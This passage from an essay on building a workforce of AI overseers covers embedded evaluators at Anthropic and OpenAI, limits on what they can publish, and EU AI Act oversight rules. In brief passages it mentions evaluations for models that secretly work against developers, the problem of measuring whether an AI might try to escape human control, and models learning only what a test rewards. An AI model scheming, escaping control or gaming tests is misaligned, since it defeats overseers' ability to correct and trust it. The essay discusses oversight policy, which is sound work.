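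AI overseers also have an advantage over weapons designers, because agents do real work every day and produce plenty of failures to learn from. But employers can often dismiss overseers to save money, which airlines can't do with their pilots.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Independent assessors who work inside AI companies can keep up with new models as the companies develop them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to evaluate models from inside AI companies.

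In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, was getting employee-like access. Six people received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies. METR can therefore employ experts even if AI companies don't think they are worth their salaries.

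A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

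OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

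METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly six months' work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have only 12 people between them. At the 15% rate in the staffing example, two teams of this size would together need only about two new experts a year, too few to support much of a training programme.

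The consulting firm Accenture could be a larger source of jobs. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At $300,000 a year per expert, $1 billion could employ more than 600 experts for five years, although some of the money will presumably go to computing and software.

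This demand depends partly on the company being assessed. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it has other business with Anthropic to protect.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too socially close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The objections about staff and authority are convincing, since METR can't make Anthropic stop anything. But METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought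 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because assessors don't yet have settled methods to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of this may only have learned what the test rewards. The first assessors will therefore have to develop methods as well as use them, which is harder to teach than a standard audit.

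### Who controls what assessors publish?

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require the removal of certain kinds of confidential information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the removed evidence.

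When a committee of the British parliament asked about the missing material, Anthropic refused to provide it. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote to the committee's chair that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's terms give it more control. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, can ask for confidential information to be removed, and doesn't let Transluce publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce can say whether these limits affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses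 to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Secrecy also limits how far the expertise can spread. Beginners elsewhere can read METR's conclusions but can't practise drawing them from the evidence. Much of what the assessors learn could therefore stay with a few people, as the knowledge of how to make Fogbank did.

### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act could create much broader demand, because it applies to ordinary companies as well as AI developers. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who is creditworthy. A company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's developer must enable them to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its decisions and stop it.

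These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers therefore have less reason to train overseers now, although a three-year course starting in December 2026 would end after both dates.

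The Act also has a wider rule about AI literacy, the basic knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The original rule, which took effect in February 2025, required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. The European Commission's draft of the Omnibus proposed that governments should encourage this instead. Neither version set an exam or a minimum standard, and a short course on chatbots wouldn't teach anyone to judge whether an agent's accounts are honest.

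The main objection to such laws is that a company can comply on paper by appointing someone who approves whatever the system recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. Such rules can make a faulty system seem safe. The overseer may also take the blame for the system's mistakes, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

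Keeping a weak overseer rather than none gives someone a salary and a chance to learn, but this isn't a very convincing argument if she has 30 seconds for each decision and nobody tells her when she is wrong. A better argument is that the Act requires the overseer to have competence and authority, so a regulator could challenge a company whose overseer has neither. However, the Act doesn't specify how to measure competence.

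Green proposes that before adopting a system, government agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. Planted errors could provide some of that evidence. For example, a bank could slip 50 faulty loan decisions into its reviewers' work and report how many they caught, which would expose any reviewer who approved everything.
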